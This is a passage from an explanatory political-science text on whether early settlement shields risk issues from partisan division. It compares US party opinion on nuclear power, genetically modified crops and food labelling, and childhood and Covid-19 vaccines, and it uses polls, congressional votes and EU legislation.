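Gallup has asked whether people favour nuclear energy as a source of electricity only since 1994, so its data cannot show how quickly voters divided after Three Mile Island. *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* give Gallup's figures for 2009, 2023 and 2025. Pew Research Center has asked two other questions, reported in *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

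| Question | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: favour nuclear energy | 2009 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| | 2023 | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Pew: favour more nuclear plants | 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Pew: government should encourage nuclear power | 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 points |
| | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 points |

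Support for nuclear power has grown in both parties since 2020, but the gap between them has stayed level on one question and widened on the others. The best evidence of narrowing comes from Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), in which 52 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats said the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Democratic support had risen 10 points since 2021, while Republican support had risen more slowly.

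The divide was never very deep, though. Between 2008 and 2018, while the parties moved apart on climate, support for nuclear power rose and fell in both parties together. In Pew's 2025 figures, the partisan gap on nuclear power was 17 points, much smaller than the 52-point gap on offshore drilling. It was also much smaller than the 30-point gap between men and women, with 74 percent of men and 44 percent of women favouring more plants.

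Many of these opinions are weak, so the size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a survey in which nearly 20 percent of people who opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. When the climate advocacy group ecoAmerica asked about turning retired coal plants into nuclear ones "if they could provide cleaner and more reliable energy", 77 percent of each party agreed (*American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V*, 2025). The wording encouraged agreement, but equally favorable wording would be very unlikely to eliminate the partisan gap on a question about climate science.

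### Agreement returns to Congress

Politicians have moved further than voters. The 2020 Democratic platform endorsed both existing and advanced reactors, and was the party's first since 1972 to favour nuclear power. The Biden administration committed more than $1 billion to keeping old plants open.

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowered licensing fees for new kinds of reactor and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear power. The House passed it 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2. Those totals exaggerate the agreement on nuclear power a little, because the same bill renewed grants to fire departments, but a similar House bill without the grants had passed 365 to 36 that February. Ed Markey, a Democrat and one of the two senators opposed, objected that the NRC would become a promoter of the industry, the old complaint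 against the AEC.

Donald Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 to speed up nuclear construction, and the tax law of that July kept many of the incentives for nuclear power while cutting those for wind and solar. Some Democratic governors also support nuclear power. Kathy Hochul of New York wants new plants in the state, though the issue still divides Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025). A new dispute over who should regulate the industry opened in June 2025, when Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, and Democrats in Congress protested that he was undermining the agency's independence.

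### Why support came back

Climate change gave Democratic politicians a reason to reconsider nuclear power, since reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide. It explains less of the change among voters. Among people who favoured more plants in Pew's 2025 survey, 40 percent gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason. But de Kirby and Nordhaus report that the people most worried about the climate have been the least likely to support nuclear power, and that in one survey more than half of Americans thought it contributed to warming. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) describes surveys in which support for nuclear power rose after 2013 while views on climate stayed much the same.

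Worry about energy supply fits the record better. In Gallup's surveys, support has usually been higher when oil was expensive, and a majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, when fuel was cheap. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite an analysis of nearly fifty years of polls which found that energy security accounted for about as much of the variation in support as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident together. Prices have risen since 2021, and technology companies now want reactors to power data centers, including a revived unit at Three Mile Island. Higher prices affect supporters of both parties, which would explain why Republicans in Pew's polls moved as far as Democrats, even though Republican leaders had not changed their position.

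Fading memory of accidents is the weakest explanation, at least if it means that younger people have replaced those who remember. Republicans over 65, who were adults in 1979, are 14 points more likely than Republicans under 30 to want more plants. But Gallup found in 2026 that young adults were more willing than older people to accept a plant nearby. Years without a serious American accident may have reassured people of all ages, but opponents still cite safety more often than any other reason.

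Party leaders could change sides on nuclear power at little risk, because few of their voters felt strongly about it and neither party had made it a test of loyalty. They could also support it for different reasons, Democrats to cut emissions and Republicans to increase the energy supply. Neither condition holds for climate change, so the nuclear case offers only modest encouragement that the climate divide can narrow.

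The renewed agreement has also caused politicians very little trouble so far. Only three new reactors started up in the United States in the decade before Pew's 2025 report. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 53 percent of Americans opposed building a plant in their own area; 59 percent of Republicans favoured it and 59 percent of Democrats opposed it. The first agreement began to fail at places like Bodega Bay, and utilities have not yet tested the second by choosing many new sites.

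## Can a risk be disputed without dividing the parties? Issue ownership and genetically modified crops

American party leaders took opposite sides on nuclear power by 1980 and on climate change over the next two decades. They never clearly did so on GM crops, although most Americans think GM food is unsafe and campaigners have fought over it for decades. One possible reason is that neither party gained what political scientists call "issue ownership", a lasting reputation for caring about an issue and handling it better than its rival.

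### What it means to own an issue

The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term "issue ownership" in 1983, and *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) made it widely known. Petrocik treated a campaign as a contest over which problems voters have in mind when they choose. Candidates can do little about their party's reputation before polling day, so they talk about the problems on which it is already better than the opponent's. Petrocik compared news reports of US presidential campaigns from 1960 to 1992 with the problems voters called important and with how they voted. Candidates did stress different problems, and voters' concerns influenced their choice even after Petrocik allowed for the usual predictors, such as party loyalty.

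In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan tested three possible sources of a party's reputation on an issue it owns: voters might like its policies, it might get better results, or it might give the issue a higher priority. The evidence supported only the last. Voters often prefer the rival's policies, and national conditions on an issue do not detectably improve when its owner is in power. But the owner does pass more major laws on the issue and spend more on it. Republicans own taxes, crime and national security, while Democrats own health care, education and the environment, and most of these reputations date from the 1970s or earlier.

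Egan defines issue ownership as a lasting positive association in the public's mind between a party and a consensus issue, meaning one on which most people share the goal, such as clean air or safe streets. A party creates this association by giving the issue priority in lawmaking and spending. Egan thinks the concept is of little use for abortion or guns, because people disagree about the goal and no position improves a party's standing with everyone.

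Pollsters measure ownership by asking which party is better able to handle an issue, and more than 6,000 such questions have appeared in national surveys over four decades. If 45 of 100 people name Party A as better at handling pollution, 25 name Party B and 30 see no difference, Party A owns the issue by 20 points. Yet all 100 may want less pollution and agree on how to get it. Ownership is therefore separate from a party's policy position and from the gap in opinion between the parties' voters. According to *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?*, both the definition and the measure that researchers borrow from Petrocik are unclear. One difficulty is that loyal supporters may name their own party on every subject, so a popular party can seem to own issues to which it has paid little attention.

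### How ownership could divide voters

A party that owns an issue has activists who want action on it, so its leaders propose laws when they are in power. The rival party would rather talk about something else. In the invented example used earlier to explain party cues, the leaders of the two parties disagreed about restricting a chemical, and their supporters ended up 22 points apart. Suppose instead that Party A's leaders call for restrictions and Party B's leaders do not mention the chemical. Of every 100 attentive Party B supporters, 8 accept Party A's argument and the other 92 split evenly, so 54 favour restrictions. Among inattentive supporters, 55 of every 100 do. Overall, 66 percent of Party A's supporters and 55 percent of Party B's favour restrictions, a gap of 11 points, half the earlier one. Party B's supporters lean towards restrictions because nobody they trust has argued against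 restrictions.

The gap widens if the issue becomes too prominent for the rival to ignore. The rival can hardly oppose clean air, so it attacks the cost of the remedy, which gives its supporters a cue of their own. American climate politics went roughly this way. Egan's findings suggest that activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, which makes its politicians less responsive to public opinion on them. The owner may therefore propose a remedy that the rival's voters are unlikely to accept, widening the gap further.

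Parties do not always avoid each other's issues. Egan notes that some studies find candidates converging on the issues voters care about. The political scientists Green and Jennings studied governments as well as campaigns, using American laws and State of the Union addresses from 1947 to 2012 and British laws and Queen's Speeches from 1950 to 2010. Their results suggest that governments concentrate on their own party's issues only under some conditions.

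### From Asilomar to the supermarket

The dispute over GM crops began with laboratory safety. In 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked researchers to put off the riskiest experiments until scientists could meet. About 140 people, mostly scientists, gathered in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The organizers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

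Some politicians wanted stricter controls on recombinant DNA research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities for several months, and members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against the bills, the feared accidents did not happen, and Congress passed none of the bills.

The Reagan administration's Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided the regulation of GM crops among three agencies under existing laws, so it did not need Congress. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a plant might become a pest, the EPA would regulate any pesticide the plant produced, and the FDA would oversee food. The agencies were to judge the product rather than the method used to make it. Like the hepatitis B vaccine, GM crops therefore reached the public through expert agencies, without a vote that could have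 put the parties on record.

In 1992 Dan Quayle, the Republican vice-president, presented the FDA's decision to treat GM food much like other food as part of a campaign to cut regulation. Democrats could have opposed the policy on those grounds, but the Clinton administration kept it and promoted exports of the crops. Farmers began planting GM soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996, and within twenty years GM varieties covered more than 90 percent of the American acreage of both.

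### The fight over labels

Opponents then turned to the states. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food, after food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it. The state Democratic Party had endorsed the measure, but the measure won about 49 percent of the vote on the day Barack Obama won 60 percent there, so many Democrats must have voted against it. A similar measure in Oregon lost by 837 votes in 2014. That year Vermont passed a labelling law, due to take effect in July 2016, and food companies asked Congress to override it.

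In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill by Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, that would have barred state labelling laws and left disclosure voluntary. The bill won 95 percent of voting Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats, a 70-point gap nearly as wide as the one on the 2009 climate bill. Politicians did divide over GM food, then, but only briefly and over a remedy. After a similar bill stalled in the Senate, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, negotiated a compromise that made disclosure compulsory but let companies use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words. The Senate passed it by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and Obama signed it in July 2016.

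### A worried public without a party gap

Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) reports surveys of American adults on a range of scientific subjects. The row on labels comes from a different survey, described in *What makes people queasy about engineered foods*, a column in The Cullman Times.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is warming because of human activity | 71% | 27% | 44 points |
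| The country should put alternative energy ahead of fossil fuels | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Government spending on basic research pays off | 83% | 62% | 21 points |
| GM food should carry a label | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| GM food is safe to eat | not given | not given | no difference found |

In a Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of Americans said GM food was generally unsafe and 37 percent said it was generally safe. Men and people who knew more about science were more likely to call it safe, but party made no difference. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted labeling requirements, which most House Republicans had voted against.

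Opposition can also be intense. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans online in the summer of 2013. Of the 803 respondents who passed attention checks and gave consistent answers, 515 (64 percent) opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Among these opponents, 71 percent, whom the researchers call absolutists, agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks. Respondents also read about people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Asking about plants and animals together may have raised the share opposed, since people tend to be warier of altering animals than plants.

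The psychologists Gray and Schein (2016) disputed this explanation in *No Absolutism Here*. Using the same data, they found that perceived harm predicted the supposed absolutists' moral judgments far better than disgust did. If they are right, evidence of safety might change more minds than Scott and colleagues expect. The disagreement matters less for party sorting, because Republicans and Democrats can both feel disgust at a food, or fear that it will harm them, without hearing from a politician.

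### Why neither American party claimed the issue

Genetically modified crops had critics on both the left and the right. Organic farmers, environmental groups and opponents of large seed companies such as Monsanto were mostly on the left. On the right, some religious conservatives objected to altering creation, and other critics distrusted the federal agencies that called the food safe. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer from a famous Democratic family, helped sue Monsanto over its weedkiller and became health secretary under Donald Trump in 2025.

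The industry also had supporters in both parties. Corn and soybeans grow in Minnesota and Illinois as well as in Kansas and Nebraska, and the 45 Democrats who voted for Pompeo's bill included Collin Peterson of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on the House Agriculture Committee. Oil and gas producers, by contrast, mostly backed Republicans. Democrats owned the environment as an issue, so they were more likely than Republicans to campaign against GM crops, but doing so would have set their environmental supporters against their farm-state members. It would also have been awkward for a party that was urging the public to trust scientists on climate. In the surveys that Scott and colleagues cite, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food safe, 51 points more than the public and the largest gap on any subject in the comparison.

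The parties' national leaders therefore said little. As a candidate in 2007, Obama promised to let people know whether their food was genetically modified, but he did not make this a priority as president. By Egan's definition, a promise without laws or spending does not give a party ownership of an issue. Republican presidents defended the technology and Democratic presidents largely did too, so the parties' supporters had no clear signal to follow.

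### Europe's conflict between governments

The European Community adopted rules on releasing GM organisms in 1990, six years before the first large shipments of GM soybeans arrived from America. Relative to first commercial use, Europe therefore acted early, as the United States did, but its dispute was far more bitter. The shipments came months after the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people through beef, which officials had long called safe. Campaigners such as Greenpeace found a receptive audience. In 1999 several governments announced they would block new approvals, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop or food until 2004.

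Stricter laws followed in 2001 and 2003. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) report in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the studies needed for approval often cost tens of millions of euros, which kept out all but large multinational companies. The rules may thus have helped sustain one of the campaigners' main complaints, that a few corporations controlled the technology.

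Approval decisions need a "qualified majority" of EU governments, at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the population. Governments often could not reach one for or against a crop, so the decision fell to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and ministers could blame it for the result. Some governments used a safeguard clause to ban individual crops that the EU had approved. France banned an insect-resistant Monsanto corn in 2008 under a conservative president, Nicolas Sarkozy. After French courts struck down that ban, the government of his Socialist successor, François Hollande, imposed a new one. In 2015 the EU let governments opt out of growing approved GM crops, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory. The dispute mostly set governments against each other and the Commission, rather than setting parties within a country against each other.

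European opponents are at least as firm as American ones. Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found that 93 percent of opponents in France and 87 percent in Germany wanted a ban regardless of the risks and benefits.

### The European law of 2026

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR reopened the question because they can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants made this way fell under the GMO laws, and the Commission proposed a separate law for them in 2023. Parliament and the national governments completed it on June 17, 2026. It entered into force that July, but the plants remain under the old rules until it begins to apply on July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission.

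The law sorts plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most GMO rules, and only their seeds and other planting material must be labeled. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide do not qualify for this category. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels. Governments may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

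In April 2026 Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the EU law on new genomic techniques, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Changeur, in *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*, reports that Austria objected to dropping risk assessments for category 1 plants and to not requiring labels for shoppers. Council of the EU (2026) records that Hungary wanted labels on all such products and wanted each country to have a choice over every plant. According to Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GMOs, the 18 governments in favour represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population, so the law would have failed without the support of one country the size of Portugal.

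Party mattered more in the European Parliament. The table shows the 2024 votes on its first version of the law, excluding abstentions and members outside any group. The data come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024).

| Group | Political position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Far left | 1 | 29 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 0 | 51 |
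| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 51 | 63 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 83 | 8 |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 118 | 27 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 32 | 26 |
| Identity and Democracy | Far right | 45 | 4 |

This is a left–right division among politicians, though an untidy one. The Socialists and the Conservatives both split almost evenly, and nationality explains some of the rest. Polish members voted 32 to 6 against, while Italian members voted 42 to 10 in favour. In June 2026, members rejected an amendment to the final text by 357 votes to 269. Most of the Greens, The Left and the Socialists supported the amendment, but so did 22 of the 26 voting members of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group (HowTheyVote.eu, 2026). A national position can also conflict with views inside a governing party. Alexander Bernhuber, a member of the European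 Parliament for the Austrian People's Party, welcomed the law although his party's coalition government had voted against it, and stressed that older genetic engineering would stay banned in Austria (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026).

### Did Americans care enough to divide?

Perhaps American voters did not sort by party over GM crops because they seldom thought about them. In a 2013 survey cited by Scott and colleagues, 54 percent of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. People can give a pollster a firm answer about a subject and never vote on it. If inattention explains the lack of sorting, GM crops offer little support for the early-protects view, since an issue few people care about needs no protection from party conflict.

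Defenders of early action can argue that the 1986 US framework kept the issue quiet by leaving decisions to agencies, so reporters had no vote in Congress to cover. But Europe adopted its rules only four years later, also before any GM crop was on sale, and the issue did not stay quiet there. The European dispute also shows that intense public attention need not produce the kind of partisan division that Americans have over climate.

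Attention in the United States rose around the StarLink recall in 2000 and again during the labelling campaigns, without opening a party gap on safety. That counts somewhat against the low-salience explanation, but neither episode tested it fully, because the parties' leaders were not giving voters opposing messages about whether the food was safe. Kennedy's appointment put a well-known critic of GM food in a Republican cabinet. If his statements led Republican voters to distrust the food more than Democrats do, the long absence of a party gap would look more like the result of missing cues from party leaders than of early regulation.

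## Can a long-settled policy divide the parties? Childhood and Covid-19 vaccines

Party leaders gave American voters few signals about GM food, but leaders of both parties supported childhood vaccination for decades, and every state wrote it into law. Since 2019, Republican and Democratic voters have still moved well apart on vaccines that American children have received for half a century. If settling an issue early protects it from partisan sorting, it should have prevented this split.

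In 1855 Massachusetts began requiring smallpox vaccination for public school students. During an outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the Supreme Court upheld the fine, ruling that a state may limit personal liberty to protect public health. In 1922 the Court let cities keep unvaccinated children out of school. By about 1980 every state required some vaccines for school entry. Most also allowed religious or personal exemptions, so parents who objected could opt out without campaigning against the law.

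### Small signs of division before 2020

Gallup found little difference between the parties in 2001, when 62 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2019 the figures were 52 and 67 percent, so the gap had grown from 4 points to 15 before anyone had heard of Covid-19. (TechTarget, which reports both pairs, dates the second to 2022, but Gallup's 52 percent comes from 2019.)

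The 2009 swine flu pandemic had already divided the parties over one new vaccine. In *Red State, Blue State, Flu State* (2011), the political scientist Matthew Baum examined opinion surveys and state vaccination rates and found Democrats more willing than Republicans to take it. A Democratic administration was distributing the vaccine, and the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners he would refuse it. Baum attributed part of the gap to people choosing news outlets that suited their politics. But the dispute faded with the pandemic and did not noticeably reduce support for older vaccines. In 2016, 91 percent of Republicans still thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweighed its risks.

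In 2015, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, California ended all nonmedical exemptions from its school vaccination rules. Democrats sponsored the law, and most Republican legislators voted against it, usually citing parental choice. The wider politics were more mixed. Two conservative states, Mississippi and West Virginia, were the only others without religious or personal exemptions, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against the California bill, was then a Democrat.

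### The Covid-19 vaccine

Democrats and Republicans were divided over the Covid-19 vaccine before one was available. In July 2020 Gallup found that 81 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans would accept an approved vaccine. As the presidential election approached, Donald Trump promised a vaccine within weeks, and Democrats' willingness dropped to just over half before recovering. Democrats' trust in a recommended vaccine evidently depended partly on who was in office.

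The first shots arrived that December. KFF, a health policy research nonprofit, compared vaccination rates in counties that had voted for Trump and counties that had voted for Joe Biden. In late April 2021, soon after every adult became eligible, the difference was about 2 percentage points. It grew to about 12 by early July and 13 by mid-September. KFF's survey that September found that 90 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose.

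County figures cannot show who in a county got vaccinated, and counties that voted for Trump also tended to be more rural and to have fewer doctors. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, used individual records instead. They matched about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 to voter registration records, and estimated how many deaths each party would have had without the pandemic, allowing for age and county. Republicans' excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than Democrats' before vaccines became available to all adults, and 7.7 points higher afterwards.

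The study had no record of who had been vaccinated, so differences in other precautions could account for some of the change. But Republicans and Democrats had differed over masks and gatherings in 2020 without a similar gap in deaths, and the later gap was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates. Both facts suggest that differences in vaccination were the main reason, at least in these two states.

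Party cues explain some of this division. The Trump administration had paid to develop the vaccines quickly, so Republicans had a reason to claim credit for them. But Morning Consult (2025), a polling company, notes that many right-wing commentators attacked the vaccines once the Biden administration was distributing them. When Trump told a rally in Alabama in August 2021 that people should get vaccinated, some of the crowd booed. Trump was popular with conservatives but, like Rick Perry with the HPV vaccine, could not persuade them to accept a vaccine they already disliked.

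Compulsion is less likely to have caused the initial divide. Most of the gap between counties had appeared by July 2021, two months before Biden announced a rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular testing. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. But arguments over lockdowns and masks had begun in 2020, so people may have already resented government orders when the vaccine arrived.

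### From the new vaccine to the old ones

Repeated surveys show that Republicans' views of older vaccines worsened after 2019. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), a survey of 5,111 adults, with Gallup figures from Salon's *Childhood vaccinations seen as not important, Gallup poll finds* (2024). On this question Gallup, like Pew, counted people who lean toward a party as its supporters.

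| Opinion | Republicans, earlier | Republicans, later | Democrats, later | Party gap, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR benefits outweigh risks (Pew) | 91% (2016) | 78% (2025) | 92% | 14 points |
| MMR prevents disease well (Pew) | 75% (2016) | 62% (2025) | 80% | 18 points |
| Schools should require MMR (Pew) | 79% (2019) | 52% (2025) | about 86% | about 34 points |
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases (Gallup) | 12% (2019) | 31% (2024) | 5% | 26 points |

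Pew describes Democrats' support for school vaccine requirements as stable. The 86 percent figure for 2025 is an estimate based on the national total of 69 percent, assuming that the parties are about the same size. The same calculation gives about 85 percent for 2019, when the national total was 82 percent, and implies a party gap of only about 6 points that year.

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about vaccine policy than about vaccine risk. More than three-quarters of Republicans think the MMR vaccine is worth having, but only about half want schools to require it. Republicans are also much more likely than Democrats to want parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy (71 versus 46 percent). Covid-19 probably turned Republicans against vaccine requirements more than against the MMR vaccine itself.

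People switching parties could explain part of the changes. Kennedy endorsed Trump in 2024 and brought along supporters who distrusted vaccines, some of whom may have been Democrats before. But switching alone would have left national support for school requirements unchanged, and it fell by 13 points. Many Republicans must have changed their minds, or younger ones must hold different views from those they replaced.

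Kennedy's appointment as health secretary in 2025 cannot be the main cause either. Republican support for school requirements had already fallen to 57 percent in 2023, so 22 points of the 27-point drop came before he took office. Gallup's explanation, quoted by TechTarget, is that Republican politicians and voters came to doubt what medical authorities told them about Covid-19 and then extended those doubts to childhood vaccines. The dates fit this explanation, but no one appears to have followed the same people from before the pandemic closely enough to prove it, and the partisan gap in Gallup's polls was already growing by 2019.

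Public confidence in older vaccines has held up better than confidence in newer ones. In January 2026, KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults whether they were confident that particular vaccines were safe for children.

| Vaccine | Democrats confident | Republicans confident | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | at least 80% | at least 80% | 20 points at most |
| MMR | at least 80% | at least 80% | 20 points at most |
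| Hepatitis B | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Flu | about 80% | 52% | about 28 points |
| Covid-19 | 79% | 28% | 51 points |

Long familiarity may protect the polio and MMR vaccines, which would give some support to the view that settling a policy early protects it from partisan division. In the weeks before the poll, however, the government stopped recommending the hepatitis B and flu vaccines for every child, so Republicans had just received a cue against those two vaccines but not the others. KFF does not report earlier answers on hepatitis B by party, so it is unclear how much of the partisan gap on that vaccine was new.

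### The federal government reverses its advice

Since the 1960s a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), has advised the CDC on which vaccines to recommend. Its advice also affects insurance cover and states' school vaccination rules. Kennedy replaced its members in June 2025. That September the new committee postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine, according to *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025). On December 5 it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the vaccine for every newborn. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, it advised parents to decide with a doctor and suggested waiting until the baby was at least two months old.

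The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Begins Process to Align U.S. Core Childhood Vaccine* (2025) that vaccinating every baby at birth was uncommon in other rich countries, which usually reserve the early dose for babies whose mothers are infected. Doctors who defended the birth dose replied that tests miss some infected mothers and that some women never get tested, while about 90 percent of babies infected at birth develop a lifelong infection. Both arguments concern medical judgment, on which countries differ, but by then a politician known for opposing vaccines had appointed the committee's members.

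In January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11. In March a federal judge blocked the cut because the agency had not consulted ACIP, according to Mosbergen's *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026). The ruling also blocked the changes to the committee's membership, and the schedule reverted to its July 2025 version, from before the hepatitis B vote. On August 10 Trump signed an executive order that endorsed a similar cut, asked states to reconsider their school vaccine requirements, and called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. Legal scholars told Mosbergen that the executive order could not change the schedule by itself. In October the committee still could not meet, and the health department was taking nominations for new members until the end of December, according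 to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

These changes have sharply lowered Democrats' trust in the CDC, in one poll to below Republicans'. In March 2020 about 85 percent of each party's supporters trusted the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. Republicans lost trust during the pandemic, but most Democrats did not. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults, found that trust in the agency's health recommendations had fallen from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats in a single year, while rising from 63 to 67 percent among Republicans. KFF, which asks about trust in the CDC for vaccine information, found a smaller drop among Democrats, from 88 percent in September 2023 to 55 percent in January 2026, when 43 percent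 of Republicans trusted it.

The Harvard result in particular looks like voters following cues, since the agency kept its name and duties and changed mainly in who ran it. But Democrats were also reacting to real changes in its advice, and a person can reasonably trust an agency less after it removes its experts.

### States take different paths

States set school vaccine requirements and have begun to divide by party. By February 2026, 25 states had departed from federal advice on childhood vaccines, according to a KFF presentation. Most of the states cutting their ties to the CDC's recommendations were Democratic. Idaho and Florida, both Republican, were moving to reduce their school requirements.

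In 2025, Florida Surgeon General Joseph Ladapo announced a plan to end every vaccine mandate in the state. Only the legislature can remove the rules on measles, polio and diphtheria, because it wrote them into law. According to the public broadcaster WFSU (2026), the state health department made the rules on hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib (a cause of meningitis), and can repeal them itself. Ladapo approved a proposal to do so in August 2026. WGCU's *Florida seeks repeal of four required vaccines for schools* (2026) reports that the proposal would also widen the religious exemption to cover moral objections.

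Florida's rules complicate Kahan's lesson from the hepatitis B vaccine, because the quiet agency procedure that added the vaccine to the school requirements can also remove it. The measles requirement is harder to remove because legislators voted for it, and KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* describes how the wider plan to end the mandates stalled. Adopting a policy quietly through an agency may prevent an early dispute, but opponents can undo it if they later take charge of the agency.

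### Countries where the vaccine did not divide the main parties

Britain had the same virus and largely the same vaccines. A Conservative government ran the vaccination programme, the Labour opposition supported it, and by early 2022 about nine in ten people aged 12 or over had received a first dose. The sharpest dispute in Parliament was over a rule requiring proof of vaccination or a negative test at nightclubs and large events. The House of Commons approved it in December 2021 by 369 votes to 126. Nearly 100 of the opponents were Conservatives, and the government needed Labour's votes to win. The dispute therefore divided the governing party and was about the remedy. In the experiment by Flores and colleagues, British voters were barely influenced by which side proposed a Covid-19 policy, which may also have helped prevent a partisan split.

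Portugal put a naval officer, Henrique Gouveia e Melo, in charge of its Covid-19 vaccination campaign and kept politicians in the background. By October 2021 it had fully vaccinated about 85 percent of its population, so supporters of any large party cannot have refused at the rate Republicans did. But Portuguese people were already unusually willing to vaccinate their children, so his leadership cannot explain all of the high uptake.

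In Germany, the main parties broadly agreed on the Covid-19 vaccine, and unvaccinated voters leaned towards a smaller party, the far-right Alternative for Germany. It won only about a tenth of the national vote in September 2021, but in a Forsa survey that autumn, half of the unvaccinated people who had voted in the election had chosen it. In a country with two large parties, objectors have no such party to support, and one of the two may come to represent them.

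### How much agreement remains

Most Republicans still support vaccinating children, which is a serious objection to the claim that Covid-19 destroyed the old consensus. The Harvard poll found that 77 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted schools to require childhood vaccines. Deseret News (2025) reports that most 2024 Trump voters in the 2025 American Family Survey agreed. KFF found that 81 percent of parents, who make the decision, backed the school requirements for measles and polio vaccines, with large majorities in each party. Roll Call's *Trump order seeks to stagger childhood vaccination administration* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a Republican and a doctor, criticized Trump's August order.

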